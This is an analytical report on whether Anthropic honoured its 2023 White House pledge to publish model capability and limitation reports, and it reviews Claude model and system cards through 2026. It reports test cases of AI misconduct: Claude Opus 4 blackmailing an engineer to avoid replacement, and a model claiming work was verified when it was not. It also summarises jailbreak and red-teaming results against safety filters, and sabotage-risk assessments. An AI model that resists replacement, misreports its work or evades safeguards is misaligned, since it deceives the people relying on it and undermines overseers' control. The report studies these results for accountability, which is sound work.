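# How Anthropic kept its White House pledge to report model capabilities and limitations

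## What Anthropic promised, and whether the promise still stands

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Anthropic and six other companies (Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust, according to the law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

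The sixth of the eight commitments is a pledge to publish reports on significant new models, covering what they can do, where they fall short, and what people should and should not use them for. The pledge is one paragraph long, and much of the difficulty in judging whether Anthropic has kept it comes from what it doesn't specify.

### The text of the pledge

The official wording is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", and those reports should include:

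- the safety evaluations that the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities
- significant limitations in performance that affect what the model is suitable for
- a discussion of the model's effects on societal risks, such as fairness and bias
- the results of the adversarial testing by which the company judged whether the model was fit to deploy

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully. The first of the eight commitments covers red-teaming, and it also has the companies promise to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in the reports. So a company that published test results without explaining how it tests would fall short of commitment one, even if it satisfied commitment six.

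Companies "commit" to publish the reports, while the reports "should" include the four items. The weaker verb leaves room for thin treatment of any single item. A lawyer could go further and argue that the companies promised only to publish and that the list of contents is guidance. That is probably a stretch, since a document with none of the four would hardly be a report on capabilities and limitations.

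The pledge also contains an explicit exemption, under which companies need to include safety evaluations in areas such as dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The reason is that a detailed account of how a model helps with making a pathogen would be useful to someone who wants to make one. But the company alone decides what is responsible, and nothing obliges it to tell readers that it has left something out. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a result that the company withheld for safety from a test that it never ran. The pledge has no such exemption for performance limitations, bias or (at least on paper) adversarial testing, although red-teaming for biological or cyber risks produces the same kind of sensitive results.

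The pledge sets no deadline, so a company that published its report six months after releasing a model would still have complied with its wording. But its stated purpose suggests a stricter standard. The companies accept that people should know what an AI system can and cannot do when they use it, so the report needs to be available by the time they start. Publication by release day is therefore a reasonable test of timeliness, though the pledge does not state it.

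The pledge also doesn't prescribe a format, and Anthropic has used three. Anthropic called its earlier reports model cards, a term for developers' documents on a model's abilities, limits, intended uses and test results. An addendum is a shorter document that updates an earlier card for a newer model. System cards are the later, longer reports, which also cover the safeguards around a model and how it behaves. Any of these could satisfy the pledge, and arguably several documents read together could too. Anthropic's own account of its public reporting lists its Usage Policy (the rules on what customers may do with Claude) and its user guides alongside the cards, and some of the material on inappropriate use fits better in those documents.

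Finally, nobody enforces the pledge. Its text assigns no agency to check the reports and sets no penalty for a company that breaks its word. Between Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and his inauguration, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* collected policy specialists' views on the value of the commitments. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute thought them broad and not "game-changing". Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals expected the underlying standards to last anyway, but pointed out that without an enforcement mechanism the commitments are only as strong as what is on paper.

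### Which models the pledge covers

"Within scope" refers to a clause near the top of the White House document, under which a commitment that mentions particular models applies only to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". This means models more powerful overall than any released at the time, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2.

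The word "current" is ambiguous. It could mean current in July 2023, when the companies signed, in which case the pledge permanently covers every later model that outperforms GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Or it could mean current on the day a new model comes out, in which case the pledge covers only a model that outperforms everything already on the market.

Whether the pledge covers Claude Opus 5 depends on whether the bar is fixed or rising. Opus 5 is far beyond anything available in July 2023, so the pledge easily covers it if the bar is fixed at that date. But Anthropic's card for the model describes it as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released. If the bar rises as more capable models come out, the pledge does not cover Opus 5, and Anthropic could have released it with no report without breaking its promise.

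The plain wording gives considerable support to the reading that the bar rises over time, because a frontier moves. The named models follow the word "including", so they look like examples of the frontier rather than a definition of it. Drafters who wanted a permanent threshold could have written "more powerful than GPT-4".

The consequences are strange, though. A company that always released models slightly weaker than its rivals' best would not have to report on any of them, however many people used them. A company's duties would also depend on when its competitors released their models. A model due out on Tuesday would drop out of scope if a rival launched a stronger one on Monday. This is hard to reconcile with the pledge's declared aim that users understand the systems they use, since most people do not use the most powerful model in the world.

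The fixed bar avoids these results, but it covers more models as time passes. Small, cheap models now outperform the leading models of 2023, and all of them would be in scope. Only the words "new" and "significant" would then limit which models need a report, and the text defines neither, so people would argue over whether a minor update or a lightweight model is significant enough to need one.

The wording does not settle whether the bar is fixed or rising. The fixed bar fits the purpose better and is the more demanding test of Anthropic's record. A company could adopt the rising bar in good faith, but Anthropic does not seem to have relied on it. On the website where it tracks its commitments, the company promises a card or addendum with each new model family (in an earlier version, with each new model), without requiring that the model beat the rest of the industry.

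Two smaller uncertainties remain on either reading. The first is the meaning of "overall", since a model can be better than its rivals at programming and worse at something else, and the text gives no way to weigh one against the other. The second is the meaning of "public". In 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Mythos Preview to the launch partners of Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not open it to everyone. This probably doesn't count as a public release.

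The administration changed the scope clause within two months. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a second group of signatories on 12 September 2023. Their document, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, repeats the reporting pledge word for word, but its scope clause covers models more powerful overall than the most advanced model produced by "the company making the commitment".

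This change was sensible because several members of the second group, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were not competing to build the most powerful general model, and the July wording might never have applied to anything they made. Comparing a company's models only with its own also means that its obligations no longer depend on when rivals launch theirs. The September wording still includes "current", so the ambiguity over time remains. The result for Opus 5 would be the same under either version, since Fable 5 is Anthropic's own model. Anthropic should be held to the July version because that is the one it signed.

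### When the pledge ends

The document has no expiry date. The companies "intend" to keep to the commitments until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" are in force, and that condition does not depend on who is president. Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI after returning to office, but an executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, while the commitments are the companies' own statements. A new administration can lose interest in them but cannot withdraw them on the companies' behalf.

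"Intend" is a weak commitment, and a company could announce that its intentions had changed. Otherwise, the pledge lasts until the right kind of regulation takes effect. The only serious candidate in the United States so far is from California.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before or when deploying such a model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, the developer must publish a transparency report on its website. The report must include the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and disclose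 the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply.

On paper, SB 53 fixes most of what is wrong with the pledge. It has a deadline, an enforcer and a numerical threshold, so whether it covers a model like Opus 5 depends on the computing power used to train the model, not on how the model compares with Fable 5. But a company could comply with SB 53 in full and still leave out roughly half of what it promised in 2023. Intended uses and restrictions correspond fairly well to the pledge's "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and the catastrophic-risk summaries correspond to the evaluations of dangerous capabilities. However, the Act does not require companies to discuss fairness and bias, which the pledge includes in its title, or significant limitations in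 performance. It covers adversarial testing only where that testing is part of a catastrophic-risk assessment.

So SB 53 has probably not replaced the pledge. That is even less likely if the duration clause applies to the eight commitments as a package, because they also include watermarking, research on societal risks and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Even if the overlap is substantial, the pledge still applied until the end of 2025, which covers most of the period in question.

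Anthropic's description of its policies also suggests that it treats SB 53 as an addition to its voluntary promises. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it calls its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, an older document on assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, as a separate, voluntary policy that can go beyond legal requirements. This is not direct evidence about the White House pledge, which Anthropic does not mention in that description.

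At the federal level the condition looks further from being met. On 29 September 2026 Trump published another voluntary accord, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, and concludes that the United States will stay with self-regulation for the major developers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the accord also covers board oversight. Because a voluntary accord is not a regulation, it cannot trigger the clause. If anything, it confirms that the federal legislation the Biden White House said it would pursue had still not passed three years later.

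### The pledge on Anthropic's Transparency Hub

Even if the pledge still stands by its own terms, Anthropic might not treat it as standing. The evidence on this is messy, and most of it comes from one part of the company's website.

In November 2024 Anthropic launched a "Voluntary Commitment Hub" (Swift, 2024, *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue*). It detailed 72 promises the company had made over the previous 16 months, going back to the White House announcement in July 2023. Anthropic's policy chief presented the hub as a way of acting on what the company says, and as a possible start to standard-setting among AI developers. The page later became part of the Transparency Hub, where Anthropic also summarises its model reports. Scholars have praised the page, and few companies had anything comparable.

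After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep to the Biden-era commitments. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, while Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia gave more or less direct assurances that they would.

A few months later the White House commitments disappeared from the hub. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies, reported the removal in a series of posts on X, and the press had picked up the story by 6 March 2025, when People of Color in Tech published *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The removal came soon after Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, and a different set of White House commitments, on image-based sexual abuse, stayed up. Both facts could suggest that Anthropic was deliberately responding to the change in administration.

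Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied in the thread that the removal was not "a change in substance" and that the company was working on a fix. He wrote, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments." People of Color in Tech took him to mean that the removal had been unintentional. The words it quotes don't quite establish that, since a company can deliberately remove a promise from its website and still mean to keep it. But they do show a founder stating publicly, after the change of administration, that the promise was still in force. That is better evidence of whether Anthropic considers itself bound than anything on the website.

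The entry was back by 28 August 2025, when a snapshot of the hub listed the "White House's Voluntary Commitments for Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI" as one of eight items (Anthropic, 2025).

Another archived copy of the page, Anthropic (2024), again lists the White House commitments fourth of eight. It is dated "Nov 19, 2024", a week before Swift's report, but its text describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project on AI and the labour market that the company launched in February 2025. Somebody must have edited the page without changing the date at the top. The copy could come from the last weeks before the removal or from some time after the repair, so it does not show what the hub contained at its launch.

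The list is also the only place where the pledge appears. Anthropic divides the hub by subject and ends most sections with a line headed "Related Commitments", which lists the promises that the section helps to fulfil. In both archived copies, the line in the section on public reporting, which describes Anthropic's model and system cards, lists the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit and the Seoul AI Business Pledge. The 2023 White House commitments are missing from this section, where one would most expect them, and from every other, so nothing in the hub connects them to the cards.

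In the 23 July 2026 version of the page, Anthropic still names the same three commitments under public reporting. It has also added a paragraph on its risk reports, separate documents published every three to six months in which it assesses the overall danger from its models, and has added newer promises, such as the Trusted Tech Alliance, to other sections. The page still has a list of voluntary commitments, but it is unconfirmed whether the White House entry is still on it. The entry's last confirmed appearance was in August 2025.

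## What the Claude model and system cards report

Nothing on Anthropic's hub connects the model and system cards to the White House pledge, but the cards are where the company would have to publish the information it promised. They have changed a great deal since 2024. Recent cards report much more than the pledge requires about dangerous capabilities and the model's own behaviour, but surprisingly little about what people should and should not use Claude for.

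### Claude 3 and Claude 3.5

Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3*, from March 2024, covers uses of the model better than the later cards do. Its section on prohibited uses lists political campaigning, surveillance, social scoring, law enforcement, and decisions about financing, employment and housing, among others. The list summarises a separate policy and is explicitly incomplete, but an employer could learn from it that Claude was not to be used to decide whom to hire.

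In the sections on intended and unintended uses, Anthropic warns against relying on Claude alone where a wrong answer could do harm, so it might help a doctor or a lawyer but should not replace one. Near the end, Anthropic briefly describes everyday weaknesses: the models make things up, get facts wrong, show bias and do less well in languages with little training data. The card also has tests for biological, cyber and autonomous risks and for social bias, so in about 40 pages it covers everything the pledge lists, though none of it in much depth.

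When Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out three months later, Anthropic published an addendum with new benchmark and safety results and relied on the older card for uses and limitations. This seems acceptable for a model closely related to Claude 3, although users had to know about both documents.

### Claude 4

The May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was about 120 pages long and contained much stronger evidence on dangerous capabilities. In one trial, people drew up plans for acquiring biological weapons, and those with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

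The Claude 4 system card was the first Claude card to include an alignment assessment, which tests whether the model behaves badly, and a model welfare assessment, which asks whether the model might have experiences or interests that matter morally. The best-known result came from a fictional scenario in which Opus 4 learned that a company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the replacement was said to share its values. The pledge mentions neither alignment nor welfare, though a test for blackmail surely counts as a safety evaluation.

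The card was less useful to ordinary users. It had no chapter on general capabilities, which Anthropic left to its launch announcement. A passage on training data, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, gives March 2025 as the date of the web data, so users can tell roughly where the model's knowledge stops.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for everyone and has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both in 319 pages:

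| Part of the card | Pages |
|---|---|
| Summary, contents and introduction | 14 |
| Catastrophic risk (biology, AI research, alignment risk) | 42 |
| Cyber | 13 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness, including bias | 17 |
| Agentic safety (risks when the model acts on a computer) | 11 |
| Alignment assessment | 119 |
| Model welfare | 34 |
| Capabilities | 56 |
| Appendix | 13 |

The alignment chapter is about as long as the whole Claude 4 card. Alignment and model welfare together take up nearly half the document.

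### Dangerous capabilities in the Fable 5 card

The second chapter covers biology, where Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as meeting CB-1. On a set of virology questions that include images, for example, the model scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.221.

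CB-2 was harder to judge. Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave each pair 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a defence for crops against an engineered fungus. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist did better than every pair with one, on both scientific quality and feasibility, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, mainly because the model rarely produced original ideas and continued with plans after detecting flaws in them. But it said this judgement was much less clear than those for earlier models.

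Six pairs are too few to settle the matter either way. Anthropic still did what it pledged to do, and it published the result that counts most against its own conclusion.

The cyber chapter describes a test in which Anthropic gave Mythos 5 50 categories of crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine and told it to turn them into working exploits. It succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, until then the most capable Claude model open to everyone.

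This chapter's capability scores are all for Mythos 5, which the public can't use. Most interfaces route cyber requests made to Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic treats Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 as nearly identical on cyber tasks and reports no separate scores for Fable 5. This is reasonable for assessing risk, but anyone who wants to know how good Fable 5 is at security work has to look in the card for a different model.

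Part of Anthropic's case that Mythos 5 isn't dramatically speeding up AI research also rests on internal measurements, and the company has published only some of them, citing competitive reasons. This gap is harder to excuse under the pledge, whose exemption for sensitive results does not cover commercial secrecy. Anthropic does at least tell readers that the measurements exist.

### Adversarial testing in the Fable 5 card

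In section 3.3, Anthropic reports the adversarial testing that the pledge calls for, in this case attempts to get past Fable 5's cyber filters. It describes these tests as essential to establishing that the model was safe enough for general release.

Most of the results are reassuring. In a public competition, people made about 100,000 attempts to get harmful requests past the filters, or "jailbreak" them. Only two attempts succeeded on individual tasks, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, which would work on most or all tasks. An automated attacker completed 5% of Anthropic's test tasks against Fable 5 and 57% against Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards.

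However, the competition tested the filters less severely than real-world attacks would. Entrants attacked Opus 4.8, protected by a similar set of filters, instead of Fable 5 itself. They could not run highly automated attacks because they had no access to the API, which lets developers connect their own software to Claude. They also could not rewind a conversation after the filters blocked them. Anthropic lists all of these caveats.

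Testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more success. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days they could sometimes get it through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a whole one. The institute cautioned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, and it was still testing when Anthropic released the model. In the executive summary, Anthropic writes only that breaking the safeguards is extremely difficult, though not impossible, which is somewhat more favorable than section 3.3 supports.

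The chapter on agentic safety also covers tests in which Claude, working as a coding agent, received malicious requests. Anthropic plainly reports that, without extra safeguards, Mythos 5 refused 90.25% of these requests, down from 95.24% for Opus 4.8.

### Bias and fairness in the Fable 5 card

About five pages cover bias, including the tests on politics and elections. The main test of social bias is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a 2021 benchmark that Anthropic had already used for Claude 3 and Claude 4. A typical question might describe an old man and a young man trying to book a taxi by phone and then ask which of them is bad with technology. The ambiguous version doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". The other version includes the answer, and the test checks whether the model follows the text or the stereotype.

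Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 correctly answered 99.9% of the ambiguous questions and 84.5% of those that gave enough information to answer. Nearly all its mistakes on the second kind came from declining to choose. It wrongly picked the stereotyped person in 51 of nearly 30,000 cases, three times as many as Mythos Preview.

These results are good, but the test has become too easy to reveal much. A model that avoids stereotypes in multiple-choice questions may still treat people unfairly when it ranks job applicants or summarises complaints from tenants. The pledge calls for a discussion of the model's effects on societal risks, but none of the card's headings cover what happens when organisations use Claude to make decisions about people.

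The political tests are closer to ordinary use. Anthropic gave 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints to Fable 5 and found that it acknowledged other perspectives 70% of the time. It also refused more often than other recent models, mostly when asked to write a one-sided essay or endorse a position. Even with these tests, bias gets the least coverage of the four required subjects.

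### Everyday limitations and uses in the Fable 5 card

The card describes many limitations but has no chapter on them. Some of the most useful are in the chapter on catastrophic risk, where Anthropic reviewed 886 day-to-day uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 to show that it could not replace Anthropic's researchers. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or checked when it wasn't. In one case it told a user that a reporting workflow was "verified end-to-end" without having run it, and the workflow failed as soon as the user tried it. Few people planning to rely on Fable 5 for work would look under AI research and development for this information, though they would want to know it.

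The results on suicide and self-harm matter more. Anthropic simulated long conversations on the subject and measured how often the model responded appropriately throughout. Through the API, with no system prompt (standing instructions to the model), Fable 5 did so in 58% of conversations, compared with 74% for the older Sonnet 4.6. On Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, a system prompt raised Fable 5's figure to 96%. The margin of error on the 58% is 14 percentage points, but Anthropic still calls the result a regression from Mythos Preview and encourages developers to add comparable safeguards. People using another company's chatbot built on Fable 5 can't easily tell whether that company has added them.

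Another, smaller problem for API users is that the model may still refer people with eating disorders to a defunct helpline. Anthropic has corrected this only on Claude.ai, through the system prompt.

Fable 5's filters are themselves a limitation. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, found that they sent users back to Opus 4.8 for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. Anthropic concedes in the card that it prioritized coverage over precision to launch sooner.

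The card covers basic facts more briefly. Its introduction has one sentence on how output quality varies by language, and its description of the training data gives no date, whereas the Claude 4 card includes one.

Section 1.3 covers appropriate and inappropriate uses in one sentence, which refers readers to the Usage Policy for prohibited uses and for the rules on high-risk ones. More guidance is scattered through the later chapters, for example that Claude.ai is for adults only, that Claude is no substitute for medical care, and that people doing legitimate security work should apply for verified access to Opus 4.8. The card no longer includes the list of forbidden decisions that was in the Claude 3 card.

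Keeping the rules in one place is sensible because Anthropic can update a single policy for all its models at once. But a general policy on prohibited uses cannot cover what a particular model is good for or where it is too unreliable to use, which Anthropic pledged to report for each significant release.

### The November 2026 card

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews their card section by section and shows that it begins with the same sequence of chapters as the June card: catastrophic risk, cyber, safeguards, agentic safety and alignment. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences in the introductory chapter, so it probably still covers uses by pointing to the Usage Policy. Much of the detail he identifies as new is in the alignment chapter, including a test of whether the model tries to protect its goals from training.

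The biology results again include an expert exercise, this time on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The equivalent estimate for Mythos 5 in June averaged 72.5 days, but the tasks were different, so the two figures are not comparable and do not show that the newer model is less capable.

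Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not meet CB-2 but wants to know what score would have changed Anthropic's mind. His complaint is fair, because in June Anthropic set pass marks for its automated biology tests but none for the exercise with biologists, which it described as the strongest single piece of evidence on CB-2. Readers can see the results in great detail but can't tell what results would have led Anthropic to decide differently.

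He disputes the conclusion on AI research outright. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In June, one of Anthropic's two stated reasons for placing Mythos 5 below the threshold was that there had been no sustained doubling. With outside estimates this close to two, Anthropic's internal measurements, which it keeps partly private, matter much more than they did.

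Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), gives the clearest account of what the models are for. It presents them as tools for the hardest technical problems, such as large software migrations and the design of electronic devices. It also explains that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. However, the announcement is marketing material, and the examples it gives are successes.

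### Length and the hub's summaries

The cards have grown from about 40 pages for Claude 3 to 120 for Claude 4, 150 for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 319 for Fable 5. The pledge is meant to help people understand the systems they use, but few people will read 319 pages to find out whether a chatbot is reliable. Even Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents regularly, skims the parts that have not changed much. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, which covers a card of more than 200 pages, advises confused readers to ask an AI model.

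Much of the length is useful because readers often need the caveats to interpret a result. Without them, the 100,000 failed jailbreak attempts would look far more impressive than they are. Some people outside the field's usual reviewers also read the cards. In *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025), a software blogger recommended the card because the launch material gave only a superficial account. The Fable 5 card opens with a two-page summary that mentions the regression on self-harm.

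Anthropic's better answer to the problem of length is the model summaries on its Transparency Hub. The Claude Sonnet 5.5 summary, in the version dated 2 October 2026, is clear and fairly candid. Anthropic explains what it means for a model to make up facts, and reports that Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones. When both are counted, Sonnet 5.5 did worse than every other Claude model in the comparison except Sonnet 5. Anthropic also discloses that Sonnet 5.5 dodges sensitive political and social questions slightly more than most recent Claude models do.

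But the text gives no figure for how often the model is wrong, so a user learns that Sonnet 5.5 is worse than Opus 5.5 at this but can't tell whether to expect an error in one answer in five or one in fifty.

The summary also covers only part of the card. The section numbers that Anthropic cites in it suggest that the Sonnet 5.5 card follows nearly the same plan as the one for Fable 5. On that assumption, the summary includes the political tests, honesty, biology, AI research and alignment risk, and leaves out the following:

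- social bias by race, gender, age or disability
- conversations about suicide and self-harm
- the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks
- attempts to jailbreak it or to hijack it with hidden instructions

Anthropic states that these are selected results and that the full card has more, but the selection changes from model to model. The summary for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and faster model, has detailed results on hidden instructions and elections but no section on honesty. Someone choosing between Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 therefore cannot use the hub to compare how truthful they are.

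The hub gives little more information about uses than the cards do. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5.5 in one line as strongest at well-scoped everyday tasks, fixing bugs, and making documents, slides and spreadsheets. That is about as close as the summary comes to stating an appropriate use. The table's row for acceptable uses contains only a pointer to the Usage Policy, and the row for benchmarked capabilities refers readers to section 8 of the card.

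## Releases with late, missing or altered documentation

Anthropic appears to have published a card or addendum with every flagship model since Claude 3 in March 2024. The doubtful cases are two models from 2023, a risk report published five days after its model, and a passage in the Fable 5 card that Anthropic rewrote within two days of release.

### Release dates and card dates

The exact release dates up to June 2026 come from *Anthropic's large language models*, an unofficial list on systems-analysis.ru that matches Anthropic's cards wherever a card gives a full date. For most later models, Anthropic lists the month of release on its Transparency Hub.

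| Model | Released | Card or addendum |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 9 August 2023 | None listed |
| Claude 2.1 | 21 November 2023 | Only the older Claude 2 card |
| Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku | 4 and 13 March 2024 | March 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | Addendum, June 2024 |
| Upgraded 3.5 Sonnet, 3.5 Haiku | 22 October 2024 | Addendum, October 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | Own card, date unconfirmed |
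| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | May 2025 |
| Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | August to October 2025 | A card each, dates unconfirmed |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Online by 24 November |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Online by 6 February |
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 17 February and 16 April 2026 | A card each, dates unconfirmed |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 28 May |
| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June |
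| Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | 30 June |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | 24 July |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 1 September |
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | September and October 2026 | A card each, dates unconfirmed |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Own card, date unconfirmed |

A date on a title page doesn't prove that a document was online that day, but there is better evidence for some models. Anthropic made its first correction to the Opus 4.5 card on launch day, so the card must already have been public. Critics were arguing over a paragraph in the Fable 5 card within hours of that model's release. The Fable 5.1 card is dated the first day of the month in which the model was released, so it can't have been late if that date is right.

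For many of the other releases, a delay of a few days could have gone unnoticed, but people read these documents so closely that they would probably have noticed a long one.

The hub's shorter summaries can lag behind the cards. On 30 November 2026 the summaries page was still dated 2 October, although Fable 5.2 had come out in between. A full card satisfies the pledge without a summary, so this lag doesn't breach it.

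### Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 2.1

Claude Instant 1.2, an update to Anthropic's fast, cheap model, came out 19 days after the White House announcement. systems-analysis.ru lists no card for it. The pledge almost certainly didn't require one, because its scope clause covers only models more powerful than a frontier that included Claude 2, and Instant 1.2 was weaker than Claude 2. It scored 58.7% on a standard programming test, compared with 71.2% for Claude 2.

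Claude 2.1 is a harder case because it was Anthropic's flagship for over three months. It could take in twice as much text as Claude 2, made things up less often, and had a trial feature for using outside software tools. The unofficial list matches Claude 2.1 to the Claude 2 card, which predates it. Anthropic may have revised that card or published test results elsewhere, but neither is confirmed.

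The pledge would have covered Claude 2.1 only if the model also outperformed GPT-4 overall, and there is little sign that it did, so Anthropic probably didn't break the pledge here. But the September 2023 version compares a company's models only with its own, so it would probably have covered Claude 2.1 as an improvement on Anthropic's best model. If there really was no report, whether Anthropic kept the pledge for all its flagship models depends on which version it signed.

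### The Claude 3.5 addenda

Anthropic documented the Claude 3.5 models in two addenda, published in the same months as the models. The addenda relied on the Claude 3 card for descriptions of limitations and intended uses.

These updates were too large for an addendum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 50.4% for Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the original card. The upgraded version in October could also operate a computer through its screen, and it solved 49.0% of the problems in a test based on real software bugs, up from 33.4% for the June version. Anthropic had written its list of unintended uses before it offered a model with any of these capabilities.

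The two versions also shared a name. Anthropic calls the October version "Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2" in its developer documentation, but someone looking up "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" could easily have read the wrong addendum. Anthropic's *Model cards*, an index page for developers, puts the latest 3.5 addendum under the Claude 3 card, so the documents were at least together.

The addenda were on time. On release day, a user could read the new test results and the older guidance, which together covered what the pledge asks for. By October, though, the guidance was seven months old and fit the model poorly. Anthropic returned to full cards with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

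### The Sabotage Risk Report for Opus 4.6

The Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of a document published after its model was released. It followed from a promise Anthropic made in the Opus 4.5 card.

Anthropic had to judge whether Opus 4.5 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. If it could, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required a written argument that the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals was acceptable. Anthropic concluded that it could not, and none of the 18 employees surveyed disagreed. But the model had roughly reached the benchmark scores that Anthropic had relied on to rule out this capability, and the judgement was getting harder with each model.

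Anthropic therefore committed to writing sabotage risk reports for all future frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5's capabilities, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. In the model's system card, it wrote that it had prepared a report on the risk that the model, acting on its own, contributes to a later catastrophe, and that it would publish the report shortly after the launch. It published the report on 10 February, arguing that this risk is "very low but not negligible".

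Anthropic had promised to write these sabotage reports but had not set a publication date, so it kept its promise. The White House pledge doesn't require a separate sabotage report, and the system card already contained an alignment assessment and tests of the model's ability to carry out sabotage.

The delay still mattered a little. People could use Opus 4.6 for five days before they could read Anthropic's argument that it had not crossed the threshold. That conclusion rested mainly on impressions of the model and another staff survey, and the promised report was meant to make such judgements less important.

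On 10 February Anthropic also corrected the wording of the promise in the Opus 4.6 card, changing "models" to "frontier models" in the phrase "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it made the change to "accurately mirror" the original commitment. The new wording is still inaccurate because it leaves out "clearly", as does the quotation in the risk report. The omission is hardly self-serving, since it makes the promise look stricter than it was.

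### Restricted, government and internal models

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model, although it restricted access to partners doing defensive security work. According to the card, this was the first model to receive a system card without going on general sale. Anthropic wanted to document the model while it developed the next generation for general use. It moved the tests of political bias and user wellbeing to an appendix because few people would use the model for ordinary conversation. The pledge probably didn't require Anthropic to publish a card for this model.

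In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security customers. If Mythos Preview was the first restricted model with a card, then no Claude Gov model had its own published card before April 2026. Whether one has had a card since is unconfirmed. Outsiders therefore have little information about how these models differ from the public ones, but the pledge covers public releases, so it doesn't require Anthropic to report on Claude Gov.

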